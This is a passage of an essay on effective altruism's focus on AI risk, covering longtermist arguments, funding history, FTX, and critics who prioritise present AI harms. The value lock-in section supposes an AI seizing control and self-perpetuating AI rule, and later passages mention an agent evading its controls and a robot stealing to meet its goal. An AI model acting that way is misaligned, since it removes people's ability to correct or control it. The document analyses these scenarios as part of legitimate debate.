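Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument a respectable academic form and a much larger audience. Elon Musk recommended it publicly, and in 2015 he spoke at an effective altruism conference. The book also made AI seem to fit the formula well. A catastrophe would affect everyone, and hardly anyone was working to prevent it, so AI would rank near the top of the list even if the problem were only modestly tractable. The book's influence is hard to separate from that of progress in machine learning during the same years.

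Funding followed from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell and drew most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Under Karnofsky, it made the risks of advanced AI a priority in 2016, and he wrote that year that he had changed his mind on the subject. Open Philanthropy became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, and in November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

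80,000 Hours had also ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it continued to advise people on many others. In April 2025 it announced that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. It argued in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that there was a chance to influence how it turned out before laws and norms became fixed, and that the organisation did not have enough staff to cover AI well alongside everything else.

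It kept its old articles online and continued to include other causes on its job board, with a stricter standard for listing them. But it would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, and it acknowledged that this would leave those fields more neglected. It called the decision a bet that might not succeed. The announcement first referred to "AGI by 2030". After January 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above 50%.

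### OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from its influence on OpenAI rather than from the money. Dario Amodei, a senior researcher at OpenAI, was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

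The Amodeis left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a donor to effective altruist causes, led the first large investment. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as a key figure in the movement's early days who distances himself from it today. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president, and Karnofsky, now her husband, works there.

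The movement's influence at OpenAI reached its limit in November 2023. Two of the four directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days.

An obvious objection is that people who feared a race to build powerful AI helped to start two of the leading competitors. *The Economist* raised it in October 2026, in an editorial that appeared in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*. *The Economist* judged that effective altruists had probably accelerated AI's progress by creating more laboratories, and so more competition.

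The founders reply that people who understand the dangers should be in control. Anthropic describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, and governments and rivals have to listen to it.

Some events in 2026 support the second half of this reply. As Singer recounts, in February Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that operate without human control. In September Dario Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of rival companies broadly agreed, which they probably would not have done if the call had come from an outside critic.

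The first half is much harder to defend. Even if AI is "coming anyway", it could come sooner, because a strong new competitor gives every other laboratory a reason to hurry. The argument had also failed the founders once before, as a reason for backing OpenAI, which the Amodeis then left. Neither side can show how fast AI would have advanced without these companies, so *The Economist*'s "probably" seems about right.

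MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, expected the rising value of AI companies to give hundreds of people large sums to donate, billions of dollars in total. Part of effective altruism's future income therefore depends on the success of an industry that many in the movement want to slow down.

### FTX

In its early years the movement encouraged some talented graduates to "earn to give" by taking a high-paying job and donating much of the salary. Sam Bankman-Fried, a physics student at MIT, took this advice from MacAskill in 2012. He went into trading, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and became the best-known effective altruist. His foundation supported many of the movement's organisations, and in 2022 FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

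FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and about $8 billion turned out to be missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Organisations that had planned around his grants suddenly lost them. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2026 that, at the time, the collapse had looked like it might be the movement's "death blow". New pledges to Giving What We Can fell from 1,600 in 2022 to 600 in 2023.

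People still disagree about how far effective altruist ideas were to blame for the fraud. *The New Republic* argues that effective altruism, especially longtermism, gives the rich moral permission to pursue wealth and power, and that Bankman-Fried admitted as much to a journalist. MacAskill at first feared that the fraud was a calculated plan to do good, but concluded that the facts don't fit that explanation. He considers it an open question what those involved were thinking.

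His interviewer, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, was less forgiving and thought the loss of reputation appropriate. Wiblin had always known that people could use the movement's ideas to excuse breaking rules, but he had expected this to be rare. Such a spectacular case so early made him think the temptation was stronger than he had thought. Wiblin's point holds whatever Bankman-Fried's motives were, because someone who cares only about expected value can justify a theft if the stolen money is likely enough to do enough good.

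By 2026 the movement was growing again. MacAskill said that pledges were rising by 20% to 30% a year, and that donations to effective charities had probably reached about $1.8 billion in the latest year, up from $1.2 or $1.3 billion. The latest figure was provisional, and MacAskill has an interest in showing a recovery, but other figures also show growth. GiveWell raised more in 2025 than in any earlier year, and donations to its Top Charities Fund almost doubled, from $64 million to $126 million. AFP reported in November 2026 that the movement was still growing, despite attacks from the Trump administration and parts of Silicon Valley.

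### Why AI safety is not the whole of it

With AI at the top of so many lists of priorities, some members had begun to question the purpose of the rest of the movement. MacAskill wrote that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. Some people saw effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that would fade away, and others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare.

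MacAskill thinks the effective altruism movement should make it a major mission to help society through the arrival of AGI, which involves much more than keeping AI under control. People could use AI to seize power or manipulate public opinion, for instance, and AI systems may turn out to have interests of their own. He argues for this partly because these problems are neglected. Hardly anyone works on them, while AI safety now has training programmes and some employers pay starting salaries of around $1 million a year including shares. Effective altruists once went into AI safety because it was neglected, and the same reasoning now gives some of them a reason to work on something else. MacAskill also wants work on global health and animal welfare to continue.

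Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", because global health and development has long received much more money.

Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with effective altruism. Around 61% wanted the movement to use its resources to relieve the present suffering of humans and animals, while 35% favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He adds that people inside and outside the movement have since become much more concerned about AI.

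Singer's own position has changed less. He says he has never been an AI doomer, and he has often criticised the attention some effective altruists give to extinction. But he now supports controlling AI to prevent disasters well short of extinction, and he no longer considers this a long-term cause.

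## Longtermism: the argument for giving priority to the far future

Singer argued that distance does not weaken a starving stranger's claim to our help. Longtermists say the same about time: suffering in a thousand years matters as much as suffering today. Toby Ord and William MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" around 2017, and MacAskill brought the idea to a wide readership in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His case has three premises:

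- Future people matter morally as much as people alive today.
- There could be very many of them.
- We can make their lives go better.

Hardly anyone denies the weak forms of these claims. It is wrong to bury toxic waste that will poison children in 200 years, even though none of them has been born. Longtermism depends on stronger forms, any of which could be false.

### What the premises require

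Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that for future people to count equally, the importance of an event must not depend on its date. This rules out pure time preference, the practice of counting well-being for less merely because it comes later. Economists also discount future money for other reasons, for instance because later generations will probably be richer and an extra dollar will do less for them. Even a 1% annual rate of pure time preference makes one life today count for as much as 145 lives in 500 years, or about 440 million lives in 2,000 years.

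Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat the argument, but they reply that almost all moral philosophers reject such a preference. Economists are more divided. In one survey of experts on discounting, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

The claim that extinction is terrible because of all the generations it prevents needs a further assumption, that the absence of good lives is itself bad. Philosophers disagree about this. A person can believe that future people's pain matters as much as anyone's and still deny that it is a loss if happy people never exist. A couple who decide against having a child, for example, do not wrong the child.

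The claim about numbers is easier to defend, because it concerns the expected number of future people. Suppose the most likely future has 10 billion people per century for a million years. A 50% chance of imminent extinction would only halve the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years would multiply it by about a hundred. Pessimists about human survival can therefore accept the claim, provided they assign some probability to a very long future.

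The claim that we can improve future lives is harder to defend, because the effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the world may be about to settle into a "persistent state", meaning one that lasts extremely long. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. If people today can make a better persistent state more likely, the benefit would last as long as that state does.

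In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill judges such opportunities by how much value a change adds, how long it lasts and whether it would have happened anyway. His main example is the abolition of slavery. He agrees with historians who think abolition was not inevitable, and he considers a return of slavery unlikely, so the campaigners may have improved the lives of every later generation. But such changes are much easier to identify afterwards. Greaves and MacAskill themselves imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science.

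### Parfit and Bostrom

The British philosopher Derek Parfit considered the loss of future generations at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, and a later study found that they do, according to the Prindle Institute (2022). Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

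A war that killed 99% of today's 8 billion people would leave 80 million survivors. Killing them too would raise the number of deaths by only about 1%. Parfit's answer therefore depends on the survivors' ability to rebuild and on the people who would have descended from them.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives would be possible if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10¹³ stars. He supposed that each star could power computers performing 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once. On this basis, each century of delay in settling it loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

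Bostrom also made an estimate that excludes simulated minds. With 10 billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives. He mentions a published figure of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but considers its assumptions too generous for a lower bound.

Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should put safety far ahead of speed, even though such numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable period is a billion years, a one-percentage-point better chance of reaching it is worth as much as 10 million extra years of using it, which is far longer than any delay people could realistically cause. Bostrom gave a different answer for people who care only about those who exist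 now or will exist anyway. They must weigh safety against speed, because the living might die before new technology could extend their lives.

### Strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that the far future should be the main priority. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish axiological strong longtermism, a claim about what is best, from deontic strong longtermism, a claim about what we ought to do.

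The axiological claim is that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. These decisions are how a society or a donor should spend money that is not tied to a cause, and which career a person should choose. The far future might begin 100 years from now.

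Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism covers only a few risks and a few kinds of decision, although many longtermists are attracted to a more expansive version that would apply to nearly every choice. A town council deciding where to build a school, for example, can ignore the minimal version.

Longtermism also has academic critics, and the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes both critics and supporters. Thorstad, one of its editors, is the philosopher who argues against the singularity hypothesis.

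### The far-future calculation

To support the axiological claim, Greaves and MacAskill need an estimate of how many people there will be. They take these scenarios from other work:

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
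| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The largest scenarios dominate any average over possible future populations. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate of expected future lives and 10¹⁸ as a low one. For readers sceptical of space settlement and digital minds, they add a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ that excludes both.

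Their AI example needs two more numbers. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1%, which they regard as highly conservative because experts tend to say between 1% and 10%. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove a hundredth of that risk. There are 10⁷ hundreds of dollars in $1 billion, so on the restricted estimate

Lives saved per $100 = 10¹⁴ × 0.001 × 0.01 ÷ 10⁷ = 100.

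At the $4,000 per life that they assume for bed nets, $100 saves 0.025 lives. The AI spending therefore does 4,000 times as much good, even if humanity never leaves the Earth. They make similar calculations for an asteroid search and for stronger health systems to prevent pandemics:

| Use of $100 | Lives saved, restricted estimate (10¹⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Main estimate (10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
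| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Reducing risk from AI | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

AI safety work is the only option that beats the nets in every column, and it comes out furthest ahead, but its estimate rests on the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much good this work does, whereas the asteroid figure comes from decades of counting objects in the sky.

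The nets do more good if only the 8 billion people alive now count, but work on AI risk does equal good if 25 billion people count. If 10 billion people are born per century, the extra 17 billion will be born in less than two centuries. Anyone who accepts the assumptions about AI can therefore reach the same result without counting trillions of lives in distant galaxies.

The assumptions about AI matter more. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves 0.001 lives even with 10¹⁴ future people, and the same sum spent on bed nets saves 25 times as many. Greaves and MacAskill consider that combination of assumptions unreasonable, but they accept that this is contentious and name the cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points in their case. They also worry about relying on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

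### From what is best to what we ought to do

Someone can agree that an option would do the most good but still deny any duty to choose it. Parents, for example, are allowed to spend money on their own children even if it would do more good elsewhere. Deontic strong longtermism therefore needs a separate argument, and Greaves and MacAskill base theirs on the size of the stakes.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that we ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal is at stake, the option breaks no serious moral prohibition, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. In a war, for example, most people accept that citizens may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families. Greaves and MacAskill think choices about donations and careers meet all three conditions. They note that their principle closely resembles Singer's and faces the same objection, that it asks too much.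 They reply that rich societies are nowhere near any plausible limit on what morality can demand.

They deny that longtermism could justify atrocities, because some prohibitions may hold however much is at stake and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term benefit. They write that France could have had liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the principle that high stakes make moral constraints and personal freedoms insignificant. If he is right, effects on the far future could be the most important factor in how good our options are without determining what we are obliged to do.

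### Ord's estimates of risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself without becoming wise enough to avoid doing so. He estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
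| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |

Ord explained some of his reasoning to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in the podcast episode *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He could use the past to estimate natural risks. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and if nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each, the chance of lasting this long would be about one in 500 million. He had no such record for AI. He put the chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that we would then fail to stay in control of our future at 20%, which multiply to give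 10%.

Ord warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI gives a range of about 3% to 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the researcher MichaelA found that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. He was also unsure whether the AI figure included misuse, such as a tyrant using an obedient AI.

High estimates of present danger raise a problem for the claim that the future will be vast. If a one-in-six risk recurred every century, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. The expected future would be five more centuries, or about 50 billion lives, far below even the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. Ord therefore thinks this dangerous period will last a handful of centuries at most, and that humanity will either fail or reduce the risks. A vast expected future depends on a good chance of reducing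 them and keeping them low.

Four years after publishing *The Precipice*, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that the existential risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw a mixed picture for AI. Language models are not inherently agents, and they have been trained on a vast amount of text about human values, so the remaining difficulty is to make those values guide what they do. But the world's largest companies had begun to race each other on AI. Ord also expected that people would be able to turn language models into powerful agents, which they have since done.

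### Value lock-in

AI also interests longtermists because it could determine what the future is like without ending it. Value lock-in is an event that fixes one set of values for a very long time, so that later generations cannot change them. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways a superintelligence could cause it.

In one scenario, the system takes over and pursues its own goals. In the other, an authoritarian country builds superintelligence well before anyone else and uses it to dominate the world. AI police then prevent rebellion, and an AI army removes the danger of a coup. Before he dies, the ruler hands control to an AI with his goals, perhaps learned from his speech and behaviour. Past tyrannies ended when rulers died, armies changed sides or foreign enemies invaded. An AI government would not age, could copy itself and would have no foreign enemies left, so it might last as long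 as civilisation.

The argument from lock-in avoids the dispute over whether it is a loss if future people never come to exist. If a large population will live under some set of values in any case, better values mean better lives. The argument holds even for someone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness. It is strongest when a human rules over other humans. After an AI takeover, the population might consist almost entirely of AIs, whose lives would matter only if AIs can have interests.

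In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill also called work on AI safety extremely neglected, and they described this neglect as crucial to their argument. Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation focused on the problem, was spending less than $30 million a year. The claim of neglect has weakened as money and people have moved into the field, and MacAskill has since turned to a different problem.

### Making a surviving future better

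MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes "surviving", which means avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment, from "flourishing", which means making the future good if we survive. Most work inspired by longtermism has focused on survival. He illustrates the difference with numbers close to his own views: humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as the best it could achieve.

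Expected value = chance of survival × quality of the future = 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best possible

Removing every risk to survival would raise this from 8% to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, without reducing the risk, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole risk of catastrophe.

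The figure of 36 compares complete solutions to the two problems, which nobody can provide. It doesn't measure how much good the next dollar would do. The 10% is also hard to check. MacAskill thinks that even a world without today's obvious evils, and with plenty of everything people now want, could fall far short of the best, but he says we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He is also unsure how much anyone can improve the quality of the future, which he calls the strongest argument against his view. He therefore claims only that flourishing deserves about the same priority as survival.

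MacAskill suggests that people could start by trying to prevent small groups from using AI to seize power, or to give advanced AI good values of its own as well as a willingness to accept correction. They could also work on rules for settling space and on rights for digital beings. His aim is what he calls "viatopia", a society that can find its own way to a very good future because existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish and people make the major decisions carefully. He prefers this to committing humanity to one vision of utopia.

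## The case for putting the present harms of AI first

AI researchers made a version of the case for putting present harms first in 2009, before the word "longtermism" existed and before most of the harms that critics now cite had occurred. The case has since grown into five separate arguments, and a critic can accept some without accepting the others. The arguments concern the evidence for each danger, the remedies available, justice for the people affected, the power of AI companies, and the chance that rules against today's harms will also prevent later ones.

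### How the case developed

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of the field. After the panel met in February 2009, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that its members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The members suggested that scientists explain to the public why such outcomes were unlikely, and that attention turn to "actionable, shorter-term challenges" such as privacy and machines that can explain their reasoning.

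The panel still wanted research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. It did not contrast future dangers with harm to present victims. One of its shorter-term worries was that criminals or hostile governments would use AI, though it knew of no case in which they had. Its confidence also rested partly on the state of the field, since AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. About five years later, Selman reported in *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear.

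Crawford and Calo (2016), who had helped organise White House workshops on AI, argued in *Nature* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of software already used in hospitals and courtrooms. There was no agreed method for measuring how this software affected people over time, so they proposed "social-systems analysis". It would examine a system's effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation, and the history behind its data. They accepted that thought experiments have value but found them too narrow, since asking whom a driverless car should hit does not help a government decide whether to invest in driverless cars or public transport.

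In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial complains that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk.

That August, Alex Hanna of DAIR and the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", published a more combative version in Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that people who promise AI will bring abundance and people who predict it will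 kill everyone are spreading the same hype, because both assume that enormously powerful machines are coming.

Hanna and Bender wrote that language models cannot reason, and compared them to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. This weakens Hanna and Bender's claim that powerful machines are a fantasy. It does not affect their list of harms, because a wrongful arrest is just as bad whether or not the software can reason.

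### Harms on the record

One argument for putting present harms first is that investigators can document them, while a catastrophe remains a conjecture. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, called the present risks "real and here now, not in a science fiction future".

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is probably the best-known example. Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which claims officials should check, and the model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials received no explanation of why the model had flagged a family. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, could have to repay the whole benefit, and many faced bills of tens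 of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered victims €30,000 each.

The news organisation ProPublica studied software that courts used to predict reoffending, comparing the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the software had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Crawford and Calo cited this result, along with a 2013 study in which Google searches for first names common among Black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-record checks.

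Newer harms involve generative AI. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample, and its total may include images of invented people or of people who had consented.

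In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. That October the company estimated that 0.15% of its users have conversations in a given week that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. This is a count of people in distress, some of whom may have found the chatbot helpful.

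Even in these cases, how much of the harm AI caused is debatable. The Dutch model did not create the rule that turned a small mistake into a huge debt, and the false accusations began years before officials started using it. But investigators could read the files, interview the families and correct one another's figures, which nobody can do for an event that has not happened.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, ranks observable risks above speculative ones. The two are harder to separate than his ranking implies, since one of his observable risks, that AI could displace 300 million jobs, is itself a forecast. He also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical that a catastrophe is near. But for most of those years no machine came close to being able to start one, so its absence is weak evidence about what will happen soon.

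### Known remedies

People who can document a harm can often work out how to stop it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. The remedy is to drop that input and test the tool in working hospitals before relying on it.

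Crawford and Calo describe a similar error in a system for predicting which patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It advised doctors to send home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care. Again, once researchers understood the mistake, they knew what to change. Nobody can inspect the faults of a superintelligence in this way, because no superintelligence exists.

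Other present harms are much harder to fix. The court software is an example, because its bias is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 250 of 1,000 in another. A tool finds 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do go on to reoffend. The results are as follows:

| | First group | Second group |
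|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| People the tool flags | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 100 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| Share of these flagged wrongly | 40% | 13% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet a person who will not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in the first group. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect tool could make all these measures equal. Engineers cannot remove this conflict, so legislators or judges have to choose which kind of fairness matters more.

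El Louadi himself rates the concentration of power, one of his observable risks, as low in tractability. He rates misalignment in a superintelligence as near zero, which is too pessimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are skeptical of the superintelligence scenario, say technical safety research has produced many ideas for keeping AI systems under control, such as having simpler and more reliable systems oversee more capable ones. Present harms are still more tractable on average, because people can see whether a remedy has worked.

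### Who bears the harm

The argument from justice starts from how unevenly these harms fall. Crawford and Calo point out that wealthy investors can have financial decisions explained to them, while low-income people often never learn why a lender rejected them. They also describe "heat maps" that Chicago police used to try to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the maps made police more likely to target those people and did not reduce crime.

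The same is true between countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (Gwagwa and Mollema, 2024) argues that a lack of agreed rules benefits the countries that produce AI, at the expense of marginalised people in the countries that only buy it. Hanna and Bender also point to the contractors who label disturbing material so that chatbots will not reproduce it. This work is repetitive and often traumatic, and companies can send it wherever pay is lowest.

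A person who has suffered a wrong has a claim against whoever did it, and an expected-value calculation leaves this claim out even if it gives extra weight to the worst off. For example, a company that has underpaid a worker owes her the money now. It cannot justify withholding it on the grounds that the same sum would do more good if it went to pandemic prevention, and making her wait would be a further wrong.

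People who worry about catastrophe can answer that it would kill the worker too, and that the poor would have the least protection. They can also point out that children who die of malaria are worse off than most victims of biased software. The argument from justice is therefore strongest when it applies to the companies and governments that caused the harm. It is much less useful to a donor who had no part in the harm and is deciding whom to help.

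### Who benefits from talk of doom

Many critics think AI companies gain from the warnings. *Nature*'s editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Investors may well conclude that a product powerful enough to end the world could also make a lot of money. If only a few engineers seem to understand the danger, politicians will turn to them for advice.

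In the summer of 2023, AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments to curtail "the most significant sources of AI risks". Hanna and Bender call the commitments toothless and complain that the wording hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real harms. Talk of machines "going rogue" also draws attention away from the people who chose to build and sell them.

*Beyond the robot apocalypse* (BMJ, 2024) links warnings that AI could end humanity to effective altruism and longtermism. It argues that these warnings are too compelling, because privacy and algorithmic bias seem minor by comparison. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the warnings to a wider group of ideologies, which they call TESCREAL.

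*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) also questions the sincerity of the executives who signed the extinction statement, arguing that if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe us out, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. The executives could reply that they are worried about later systems, but then it is less clear why the danger was as urgent in 2023 as an ongoing pandemic, or as nuclear war after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

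This argument gives governments a good reason to seek advice from people the industry does not pay, but it does not show that the warnings are false. A company can profit from a true statement. Companies do not normally try to attract customers by telling them that a product may kill them, and many of the people who signed had no shares in an AI company.

### Rules that guard against both

Some people who take catastrophe seriously agree with the critics about what to do next. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. A law requiring companies to report serious failures would apply to a discriminatory benefits model now, and it would also apply if an agent later evaded its controls, by which time the regulator would have years of practice.

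Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures "no regret" policies, because they help however AI develops. Their examples include protection for whistleblowers, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, and more technical expertise in government.

The overlap is only partial, since an audit of a hiring tool will not reveal whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen. Some policies even conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour the open release of AI models because it limits the power of a few large companies, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

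### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a broader case for attending to ordinary harms. Unlike Hanna and Bender, they accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. They expect it to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did.

It takes time for new methods to become products, for people to adopt the products, and then for organisations to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Regulation and caution slow adoption further in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

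Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI both arise mainly when people use it, so slow adoption would leave time to notice mistakes. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They argue that its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. If they are right, the worst consequences of AI will resemble those of the Industrial Revolution, such as inequality, bad working conditions and the concentration of power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" was not meant to make such problems sound trivial.

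Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, however. Kapoor and Narayanan note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. They propose building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their computer systems before resorting to restrictions on which models companies may release. They admit that governments have been slow to do this.

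The argument from slow adoption also doesn't apply to AI laboratories, which can use their newest systems for their own research from the first day, however slowly hospitals and banks adopt them. The argument is therefore much better as a forecast of AI's effect on jobs than as a reason to expect that nothing will go badly wrong.

### Price's reply and the critics' answers

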